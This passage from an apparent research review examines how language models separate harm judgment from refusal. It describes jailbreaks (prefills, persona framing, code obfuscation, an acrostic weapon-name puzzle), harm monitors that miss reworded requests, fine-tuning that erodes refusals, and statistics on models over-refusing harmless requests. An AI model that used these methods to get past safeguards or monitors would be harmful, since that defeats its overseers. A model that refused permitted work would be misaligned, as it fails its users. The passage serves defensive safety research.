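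### A monitor that reads the prompt

Because a prefill can't change the prompt's activations, a monitor that detects harm from those activations will work as well during the attack as before it. The probe flagged every harmful request in the attacked set and none of the everyday ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* notes that this result only reflects the probe's normal accuracy on familiar data, and that classifiers screening prompts before the model answers are equally unaffected by prefills.

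The probe's accuracy did not carry over well to new phrasing. It gave harmful requests from the benchmark used in training an average score of 0.97, but those from another collection averaged 0.49. Adding a second source of harmful examples to the training data made the probe more sensitive, but also raised the share of alarming but harmless requests it flagged from 12% to 64%. Wang and colleagues found similar failures in larger models. A monitor that is unaffected by prefills can therefore still miss a harmful request that is worded differently.

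### Attacks that hide the harm

Role-play and prefills leave the harmful request visible, but other attacks disguise it, which could prevent the model from judging it harmful at all. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the harm and refusal directions to rise together. It also compares three classes of attack in Llama-3.1-8B, using only prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks. It measures harm at the last instruction token and refusal at a post-instruction token.

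| Attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Apparent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low | Broken link |
| Rewriting in innocent terms | Lower than for harmless requests | High | Lost harm judgment |
| Hiding the request in code | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Lost harm judgment |

Persona framing produces the same pattern that the role-play study found, although the two studies used different prompts and measured harm at different tokens. Code obfuscation fits what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, because the model seems not to detect that the request is harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal.

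The result for rewriting is harder to explain because these prompts all succeeded despite high readings on the refusal direction. If that direction measured a decision to refuse, the model should have refused. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from harmful and harmless requests, so the refusal direction may contain some harm judgment. In that case, the model might have recognised the harm a few tokens late instead of missing it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B make the classification even less certain. In one late layer, rewritten prompts had moderate to high readings for both harm and refusal, but the harm reading averaged over prompts was negative in many other layers.

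A low reading at the last instruction token could also arise simply because a disguised prompt may end with code or other text far from the harmful part, and a direction computed from plain requests may not fit that position. Averaging over the tokens of the request, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, reduces this problem but is hard when the attack has rewritten the request or scattered it through a program.

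### Recognising harm too late

Chua and colleagues then computed new harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. During these tokens, the harm reading rose to the level of other harmful prompts for persona framing and rewriting, but only moderately for code obfuscation. The models therefore seem to represent some content as harmful while writing it, even when they showed little sign of doing so while processing the prompt.

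This is weaker evidence of harm judgment than the readings from requests. The new harm direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so it may respond to any text about a dangerous subject. For the main comparison, the researchers also used each attack's highest reading across tokens, which favours high values.

In Llama, the harm and refusal readings both returned under persona framing and rewriting, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signals arrive after the model is already set to comply. The prefill experiments support this, since adding the harm direction to the second half of the answer restored very few refusals.

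Within one answer, a model can lack a harm judgment at first and then fail to act on it once it forms. Researchers traced such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a puzzle that hid a weapon's name in the first letters of other words, along with a request for instructions to make the weapon. They followed the influence of learned features on each word of the answer. The model worked out the letters separately, and its activations did not represent the complete word until it had written it, so it had formed no judgment about the weapon before it began to answer.

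Even after writing the word, the model did not connect it to the request for instructions. At this point, when the researchers activated a feature for making that weapon, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. The link from harm judgment to refusal still worked, but the model had not judged the request harmful.

Without that intervention, the model restated the request in its own words, and the harmful-request features then became active. It still finished its sentence before refusing at the start of the next one. The harm judgment was already present, but the model's tendency to stay grammatical and consistent delayed the refusal, much as a prefill does.

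Adding an instruction to leave out punctuation made the attack somewhat more effective, apparently because it removed the sentence breaks where the model tends to switch to refusing. Following a format instruction can therefore delay a refusal without making the request seem less harmful. However, the trace covers only one attack, and the method does not explain how attention patterns form, though sentence breaks seem to have much of their effect by shaping those patterns.

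## Evidence from weights and training

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's activations without changing its weights. If harm judgment, refusal and instruction following depend on different weights, deleting or retraining the weights behind one should leave the others working. Researchers have looked for such weights and tracked how these behaviours form during training. They mostly compare safety with *utility*, or general helpfulness, which includes instruction following along with skills such as maths and factual recall. Few isolate format compliance.

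### Shared neurons, separate directions

Two behaviours can use the same weights and still have different directions in the activations. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. Suppose one neuron's vector is (1,0) and another's is (0,1). If their activities are 1 and 1 during a helpful answer and 1 and −1 during a refusal, they add (1,1) in the first case and (1,−1) in the second.

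These two vectors are perpendicular, with a cosine of zero, but both behaviours use both neurons, so a search for the responsible neurons would find complete overlap. Conversely, neurons with no weights in common can write along the same direction.

### Safety neurons and helpfulness neurons

In an early search, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something like the first case. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models to follow instructions, then trained them further to prefer harmless answers. The training could only turn each MLP neuron's activity up or down, so every neuron kept the same output vector. They ranked neurons by how much their activity on the same text differed before and after the safety training.

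To test the top neurons, the researchers had the model without safety training write an answer, and at every token they replaced those neurons' activity with that of the same neurons in the safety-trained model. Doing this for 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. Replacing the activity of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same set of top neurons.

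Chen and colleagues then repeated the search with models trained to be helpful. The rankings of safety and helpfulness neurons correlated strongly with each other, and much less with those for reasoning or information extraction. About 15,000 neurons were in the top group for both safety and helpfulness. The table shows the effect of copying the activity of only these shared neurons from one model to the other. A higher harm score means the answers are less safe.

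| Model | Helpful activity in the safety model: harm | Helpfulness | Safety activity in the helpful model: harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

The same neurons therefore support both aims, but each aim requires a different pattern of activity. The researchers propose that this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

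The test exaggerates the conflict between helpfulness and safety, though, because both scores come from prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. A detailed answer to a harmful request is by definition more helpful and less safe. Testing helpfulness on harmless requests would show whether the conflict extends beyond refusal. The training method also kept the models from building new components for safety, which they might do in ordinary training.

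Later studies disagree about how specialised these neurons are. *NeuronTune* (2025) found safety and utility neurons in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, including some that served both purposes. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) describes safety neurons in a Qwen model as fairly specialised, because switching them off damaged safety far more than switching off random neurons did. That comparison shows that the neurons matter for safety, but it does not show whether they also matter for other functions.

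It is also unclear which part of safety the neurons carry out. Chu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons must be transforming an existing signal, because an MLP sees only one position at a time and so can't detect which word in a request is harmful. An MLP neuron can't compare words directly, but it could still respond to an alarming word at that word's own position. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) reports a similar sequence, in which early layers register harm from context, later MLPs pass on a signal, and a few neurons in the last layer control whether the model answers or refuses. Instruction following showed a comparable order, from early neurons to late ones, so the order alone doesn't distinguish it from harm judgment.

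### The case against a separate safety region

If safety had its own region of the weights, developers could protect that region while they retrained the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions that accounted for most of the change. They did the same for models they had trained only on safe answers. These directions are the natural candidates for a safety subspace.

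Next they trained the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change Δ that lay within the candidate subspace:

Δ' = P_k Δ

P_k projects onto the top k directions. If the subspace they span were specific to safety, it should retain more of the harmful change than of the maths change. Instead, it retained about the same share of both. For a given share, changes within this subspace had a larger effect on harmfulness than changes within a random one, but the same was true of maths skill. Any training therefore seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

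The opposite test removes the candidate directions. The researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. For the largest Qwen model, this training raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and the harm score from 1.30 to 1.96, on a scale of 1 to 5. One projection that lowered the harm score to 1.60 also lowered accuracy to 75%. A random projection of the same rank gave the same accuracy and a lower harm score, 1.48, so targeting the supposed safety directions had no advantage.

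They also compared activations on maths problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. If Q_A and Q_B hold the dominant directions of two sets, and k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

The overlap score is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the models have no distinct safety subspace in their activations either.

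This last conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts both spread over the same 20 dimensions, but the harmful ones sit slightly further along one of them. The overlap would be 1, but a difference in means would still easily find the harm direction. The measure also favors high-variance dimensions, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's refusal direction lies in the lowest tenth. So the result doesn't conflict with the steering experiments, which need only one direction, not a whole subspace reserved for safety.

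### Whether different datasets find the same region

Another way to test for a safety region is to search for it repeatedly. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four published search methods to ten sets of harmful requests. They scored agreement as the number of components that all ten searches selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. They then removed components that also mattered for ordinary instructions and scored agreement again on the rest.

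| What the method selects | Agreement | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by effect on the loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, by effect on the output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in a small trainable add-on | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The first two rows are variants of one method. The researchers could not fully evaluate the fourth method, which selects whole layers, because they could not reproduce its second stage. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

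The fall in the last column is the more informative result, because agreement can fall only if utility components made up a larger share of the components that all ten searches selected than of those that at least one search selected. Much of the stable part of a "safety region" therefore consists of components that the model also uses for general tasks, perhaps because it has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

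The agreement scores are weaker evidence against a shared core than they look, because a score can be low even when most of each region is shared. Suppose ten searches each select 100 weights, of which 60 are the same every time and 40 are unique to that search. The score is the 60 shared weights divided by the 460 selected in total, or 0.13. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so scores of 0.2 or 0.3 are evidence of a core, but they don't show that freezing it would keep a model safe.

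### Weights for writing harmful text

Orgad and colleagues reached a more positive result by asking about a different behaviour. Their study, which also appeared at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for weights that a model needs to *write* harmful answers, whether or not it would normally refuse. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken Llama and Qwen models and gave every weight W a score:

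I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on the harmful answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W), so removing a weight with a strongly negative score raises the loss, which means the weight helps to produce the answer. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

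Researchers removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. When the opening of the answer was prefilled, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Removing random weights of similar size from the same places had almost no effect. Removing weights selected using only one category of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in others, such as hate speech.

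The method excludes weights that matter for ordinary instructions, so some separation from utility is built in. But that can't explain the whole result, because using the same procedure to target factual knowledge reduced both factual accuracy and harmful writing.

Pruning reduced instruction following more than any other ability tested. Some of this loss was over-refusal. The pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%, while the Qwen models often apologised but then mostly answered. The weights for harmful writing are thus largely separate from those for factual recall, but less separate from those for instruction following. The results don't show whether format compliance in particular declined.

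The two negative studies can also be right. Tens of thousands of weights scattered among billions barely affect the dominant directions of any one weight matrix, so the subspace test would probably miss them. Model size may also matter. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful writing from utility at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion, the largest size in the subspace study, they could do so only with a significant loss of utility. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Finally, searches for safety weights usually measure how a model produces refusals, which may depend on different weights from those used for harmful writing.

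### Writing harm, judging it and refusing

In the pruning study, the researchers also selected weights for refusing, for explaining why a request is harmful, and for *detection* (answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether a request is harmful). The sets for any two abilities shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. The table shows the effect of removing each set. Harmful answers have a score from 0 to 1. The researchers used a prefilled opening to obtain these answers, except where they had removed the refusal weights.

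| Weights removed | Refuses harmful requests | Calls harmful requests harmful | Calls harmless requests harmful | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: none | 85% | 99% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful writing | 99% | 100% | 32% | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | 6% | 99% | 39% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: none | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: harmful writing | 100% | 90% | 8% | 0.00 |
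| Qwen2.5-14B: refusal | 4% | 63% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B: detection | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |

Harmful writing and refusal depend on different weights, and removing either set leaves the other ability intact. Whether a study finds that "safety" has its own weights therefore depends on which behaviour it measures.

Harm judgment is harder to separate from refusal. With their refusal weights removed, Llama judged 39% of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen failed to recognize 37% of harmful ones. The steering experiments suggested a stronger separation, because adding a refusal direction did not make models judge harmless requests harmful. Removing weights may be less precise than steering, or some weights may contribute to both refusal and harm judgment.

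The last row looks like the best evidence that refusal can survive the loss of harm judgment, but pruning may have removed only Qwen's tendency to answer "yes". The pruned model answered "no" for every request, harmful or harmless. It still refused 81% of harmful requests, so it presumably still registered the harm in some form. In Llama, pruning failed to isolate harm detection. Attempts to remove it also damaged factual recall and coherence, which suggests that harm judgment there depends on general language understanding.

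Different searches can find different sets of weights that all matter for the same behaviour, so a successful deletion doesn't show that the deleted weights are the only ones involved. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal in two ways, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. In Llama, the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%, yet deleting either one ended most refusals.

### When each part forms

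Training checkpoints offer another way to separate these behaviours, since abilities that form at different times are unlikely to be a single computation. Reblitz-Richardson used 25 of the checkpoints released from throughout OLMo-3-7B's training to track the moral subspace, a set of directions that he later patched to see what refusal depends on.

The moral subspace formed during pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text. Its cosine similarity to the final pretrained version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly moved it.

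A direction from the pretrained model had a cosine of 0.155 with the refusal direction of the finished chat model, compared with a null value of 0.070 for random directions. The pretrained model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, this precursor stabilized but did not move closer to the final refusal direction, as their cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

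Noise can't explain the low figure, since directions from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The general rotation during fine-tuning doesn't explain it either, because a turn of 40 degrees would lower a cosine from 1 to only about 0.77. A stronger objection is that a pretrained model has had little or no training in refusal, so the "precursor" may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine would then compare the pretrained model's harm direction with the fine-tuned model's refusal direction. That would still support a distinction between harm and refusal, but it would be weaker evidence on whether refusal originates elsewhere in the pretrained model.

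The pruning study used checkpoints from the same model family. The table combines both sets of results. Its last column gives the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved with refusal disabled and factual accuracy falling by at most 10 percentage points.

| Stage of OLMo-3-7B | Moral subspace: cosine with its pretrained form | Harmful answers removed by pruning |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.999 | not tested |
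| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.757 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.757–0.759 | 95.6% |

Moral representations thus appear first, the final refusal direction appears after pretraining, and the weights for harmful writing become separable mainly during preference optimisation. This evidence comes from one model family. Orgad and colleagues note that a controlled experiment would be needed to show that preference optimisation itself causes the last step. The timeline also uses moral judgment only as a stand-in for harm judgment.

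### What the wording of refusals teaches

If refusal forms during later training, its character should depend on the examples. Safety examples usually pair a harmful request with a *refusal statement*, such as an apology, followed by a rationale that explains the danger. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmless requests are ones that sound harmful:

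| Answers to harmful requests in training | Complies with harmful requests | Complies with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2% | 39% |
| Statement only | 3% | 48% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 71% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4% | 80% |
| Varied statements and rationale | 2% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 2% | 44% |

Removing the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, although compliance with a second set of harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. A model can therefore learn to withhold harmful help without learning a stock refusal. Rationales that named the requested act worked best, perhaps because they made the model consider what the user wanted and not just alarming words.

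The most revealing variation is the neutral greeting, which caused almost as much over-refusal as an apology even though it has nothing to do with refusal. A fixed opening seems to give the model a shortcut, in which an alarming word triggers the opening, which then leads to a warning. The form of the training answers can therefore make it harder for the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which it might otherwise do based on their content.

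A further test supports this account. When Kim and Kim added refusal statements only to answers about requests containing the word "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance hardly changed for "kill", "drug" or "steal", but it fell from 60% to 42% for "money", so the effect was not perfectly specific. They did not measure harm directions inside the models, so it is unclear whether the refusal statements weakened harm judgment or just allowed refusal to bypass it.

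### Harmless lists that weaken refusal

Training on harmless instructions can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and found that some categories of harm, including malware and fraud, were consistently more vulnerable than others.

The form of harmless training examples seems to affect how much they weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched two collections of harmless instructions for the examples most similar to harmful ones, measuring similarity either by the model's activations or by how each example would change its weights. After training on 100 of these examples, Llama 2 complied with 71% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples and 66% after training on 100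 openly harmful ones. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems.

This doesn't prove that lists are the cause. Harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, so a search for similar examples would tend to find lists even if some other shared feature were responsible. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) varied the style directly. Training Llama-3.1-8B on requests for lists made it more vulnerable to harmful requests for lists, even when the test prompts asked for a list in different words. The model also became better at following that style of instruction and generally worse at following others.

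This is some of the most direct evidence that training in format compliance can change refusal. Format compliance and harm judgment may still be separate computations. Training on lists could make the model more likely to begin its response with a list than a refusal, without changing its harm judgment. Measuring the harm direction before and after the training would test this.

*DataShield* (2026) connects the damage to the activations by ranking harmless examples by how far they shift a model along a direction for compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made models much less safe, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked made them safer than before. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that teaches a model to comply after refusing, by training it on harmless requests with answers that do the same. This defeats defences that protect only the opening words.

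Training on ordinary, harmless instructions seems mainly to expose Llama-3.1-8B's existing ability to write harmful text. After Orgad and colleagues trained the model this way, its harmfulness score was 0.30, but only 0.04 if they had first removed the weights for harmful writing. Removing those weights protected the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model less, lowering its score from 0.22 to 0.15.

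## What separation and entanglement imply for jailbreak robustness

Developers can defend a model against jailbreaks by retraining it to refuse more reliably, or by adding a monitor to catch harmful requests the model fails to refuse. How the model connects harm judgment to refusal partly determines which defense is likely to work.

### Weak points of each arrangement

If harm judgment is separate from refusal, it can survive an attack that prevents the refusal, as seems to happen with persona prompts and prefilled answers. A monitor can then read the judgment and block the answer. But the link between judgment and refusal is a weak point, because an attacker who breaks it doesn't need to disguise the request.

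Tying harm judgment to refusal would protect the link between them, but there are two ways to do it. The model could refuse whenever either signal is high, so an attack would have to suppress both. The two signals could also merge into one, and then an attack that suppressed it would disable both harm judgment and refusal.

| Arrangement | Attack suppresses refusal | Attack disguises the harm | Harmless request looks harmful |
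|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals, joined by a link | Complies, but a monitor can see the harm | Complies, and a monitor misses it | May still answer |
| Either signal triggers refusal | Refuses | Refuses if the refusal signal stays high | Refuses |
| One shared signal | Complies, and a monitor misses it | Complies, and a monitor misses it | Refuses |

The last column shows the drawback of tying refusal to harm judgment. If a model wrongly judges 10% of alarming but harmless requests to be harmful, and a separate refusal step lets half of these through, the model refuses 5% of the harmless requests. If every judgment of harm leads to refusal, it refuses all 10%.

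In both cases, training a model to follow instructions better could make it easier to jailbreak if instruction following competes with refusal over the first words of the answer. The experiments with single-letter answers and with training on harmless lists give some reason to expect this.

A defence can also work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. An experiment tests whether harm and refusal are separate signals only if a single shared signal would have produced a different result.

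### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues designed HARC to protect the link. Their training method has five steps:

1. Find a harm direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at a post-instruction token, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.
2. Find a second pair of directions in the answers by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. Harmful answers minus helpful ones give the harm direction, and refusals minus harmful answers give the refusal direction. (Ablating the original refusal direction makes the model produce the harmful answers.)
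3. Choose up to four layers where harm and refusal point in different directions, but where each has a similar direction in the prompt and in the answer.
4. Train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with a penalty for low readings on the harmful ones and for positive readings on the harmless ones.
5. Recompute the directions every 200 training steps, and blend 30% of the new direction with 70% of the old.

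The third step matters because separation varies with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12, where all four directions nearly share one axis, and are close to perpendicular by layer 27. HARC trains layers 25 to 28 of this model.

The penalty in the fourth step is a *margin loss*. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions. The penalties are

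harmful request: L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless request: L = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The margin m is 0.5. If a harmful request has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal reading. The penalty disappears once both readings reach 0.5. The same formulas apply to the average over the first 32 tokens of the answer.

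Two further loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its word probabilities on harmless requests close to the original model's. The second has ten times the weight of any other term. Training updates only a small set of added parameters, equal in number to about 1% of the model's own.

Recomputing the directions makes it harder for the model to satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* used a harm probe to train models that had no working refusal mechanism. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to move their activations across its boundary but still wrote mostly harmful text, in which the harm remained readable.

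The margin loss in Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling does not make refusal depend on harm judgment, despite the method's name. Each term raises or lowers one reading, so a model could satisfy both terms with two unconnected mechanisms. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect. After training, the harm and refusal directions became more alike in the trained layers, which suggests that the signals had partly merged. That would bring the model closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one, and an attack that found the shared direction might suppress both signals.

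#### Results on attacks and harmless requests

Chua and colleagues tested HARC on four classes of attack: repeated rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code obfuscation. The harm score in the table is the average over all four. The next two columns show refusals on two sets of requests that the model should answer, and the last column shows the share of IFEval prompts whose instructions the model followed.

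| Model | Harm score | Over-refusal, first set | Over-refusal, second set | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 52.1% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 53.6% → 51.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 59.6% → 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 67.6% → 64.0% |

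The paper calls the first measure attack success rate and reports that it fell by a factor of 4.67 in the smaller Llama model and 4.75 in the smaller Qwen. But the measure is a rescaled average of a judge model's 1-to-5 scores, so Llama's drop from 0.430 to 0.092 is a drop in the average score from 2.72 to 1.37. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly evasive. The scores show that answers became much less harmful, but not how often attacks succeeded.

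General ability hardly changed in the smaller models. The average over five benchmarks went from 0.668 to 0.670 in Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 in Qwen.

Over-refusal mostly fell in the smaller models, probably because HARC also trains the model to keep both readings low on harmless requests. In the larger models, over-refusal rose on both sets. Chua and colleagues describe it as close to the original level, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model refused more than five times as many requests in the second set as it did before HARC.

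Low harm scores mean little without these other columns. A competing method that alters the model's activations brought Qwen2.5-7B's harm score down to 0.019, but the model then refused every request in both harmless sets and satisfied 0.4% of the IFEval prompts. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* found a similar trade-off in models trained repeatedly against jailbreaks. None of the proportions of harmless training examples it tested gave acceptable results for direct safety, over-refusal and robustness to unfamiliar attacks together. Models trained against one class of attack also stayed vulnerable to others. HARC did better than these findings might suggest, given that its training used plain harmful requests and none of the four attacks.

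#### How much the coupling contributes

HARC includes ordinary refusal training, which would make a model safer without any coupling. Chua and colleagues therefore trained versions with some parts left out. These harm scores average over three of the attacks, without nested fiction:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal text only | 0.180 | 0.312 |
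| Refusal text, with harmless behaviour preserved | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 0.173 |

The variant in the third row omits only the coupling terms. It achieves about 70% of HARC's improvement in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so the coupling terms account for only part of the improvement.

Training on refusal text alone also lowered the harm scores, but Llama then refused 24% of the first set of harmless requests and Qwen refused 34%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute this kind of over-refusal to repetitive safety data. Only about 5% of the two-word sequences in such data are distinct, compared with about 20% in general instructions. A larger share of safety examples also concentrates the activations' variance in fewer dimensions. Their explanation fits Kim and Kim's finding that stock openings cause over-refusal.

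None of the versions raises the refusal reading without also raising the harm reading. Comparing them with one that did would show whether raising both matters or whether a stronger refusal signal is enough.

Code obfuscation is a better test of the explanation. In Llama, a request hidden in code barely registers as harmful in the prompt, but some sign of harm appears while the model writes its answer. Training on the answer should therefore help more than training on the prompt.

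| Coupling applied to | Llama: harm score on code attack | Qwen: harm score on code attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Prompt | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Answer | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Llama shows the predicted pattern and Qwen shows the reverse. In both models, coupling at both positions did worse than coupling at one. Some of these differences may be noise, since each score comes from 100 prompts and most versions had only one training run.

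Even full HARC left the activations for code attacks close to those for harmless requests. Chua and colleagues explain that coupling can only amplify a harm signal that already exists. But adding the coupling terms lowered the harm score by 0.10 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, so part of their effect must come from something other than amplifying that signal. HARC clearly defends against these attacks, but the evidence for its proposed mechanism is mixed.

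#### Whether following instructions better costs safety

The same data allow a rough check on whether refusal competes with instruction following. Before HARC training, the larger Llama and Qwen models both followed more format instructions than the smaller ones. Chua and colleagues say that larger models also comply more with jailbreaks because they understand them better. Llama did comply more with size, as its harm score rose from 0.430 to 0.618, but Qwen's score fell from 0.632 to 0.523.

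HARC's safety gains also required little loss of format compliance. IFEval scores fell by less than four points in three models and rose by five in the largest Llama. Training on refusal text alone did more damage, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.6% to 33.1%. How a developer trains refusal therefore seems to matter more than any fixed trade-off between safety and format compliance.

However, IFEval consists of harmless requests, which a model has no reason to refuse. The competition that Wei and colleagues proposed should appear when a harmful request comes with a format instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. Giving a HARC-trained model harmful multiple-choice questions and telling it to reply with a letter would test this directly.

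#### Limits of the threat model

Chua and colleagues assume an attacker who can write prompts but can't change the model's weights. When they instead gave the attacker access to the weights of the smaller Llama model, training on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC's protection. Ordinary refusal training failed at about the same point. Circuit Breakers, a method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text more broadly, gave partial protection until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's weakness to the small part of the activations it changes, which limits damage to other abilities but leaves an attacker little to reverse.

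The HARC experiments also did not include attackers who know how the method works. Such an attacker could search for prompts that suppress the two trained directions, which would most directly test whether coupling creates a shared weak point.

### Monitoring the harm judgment

HARC is meant to repair the link between harm judgment and refusal, while Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues propose, bypasses it. Latent Guard checks whether the model's activations at the last instruction token are closer to the cluster of harmful prompts or the cluster of harmless ones. If they are closer to the harmful cluster, the system can cut off the response even if the model would not have refused.

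Zhao and colleagues compared their guard, Latent Guard, with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. They tested both on prompts that had already jailbroken the model. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of prompts and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8%. On jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes or prompt templates, Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard was also particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Accuracy on harmless requests matters because a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on attacks.

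Unlike HARC's overall results, the guard's success on the persuasion prompts directly supports separate signals for harm and refusal. The model had answered all of these prompts, so if it used a single signal for both, that signal should have been low on most of them, and a guard relying on it should have failed. The result is weaker evidence that the guard detects a judgment the model uses, because the guard might instead be detecting a dangerous topic or characteristic phrasing, as Wang and colleagues found with other probes.

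The 75% figure may not carry over to other models and attacks. The rewritten prompts that Chua and colleagues studied in Llama-3.1-8B had lower harm readings than harmless requests, so a guard based on that reading would let them through. Persuasion and rewriting are different attacks, but both are meant to make a harmful request seem acceptable, and a monitor that relies on the model's judgment will repeat the model's mistakes.

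#### After further training

A monitor for an open model also has to work after fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can train the model to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report that such training has little effect on the model's internal harm judgment, so a monitor based on that judgment can still detect harmful requests after the model stops refusing them.

Fine-tuning seems to do much more damage to the refusal signal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on only ten synthetic harmful examples and tracked a cone of refusal directions. Harmful prompts produced weaker and weaker signals within the original cone, and the cone itself moved. *RefusalGuard* proposes protecting these directions during training.

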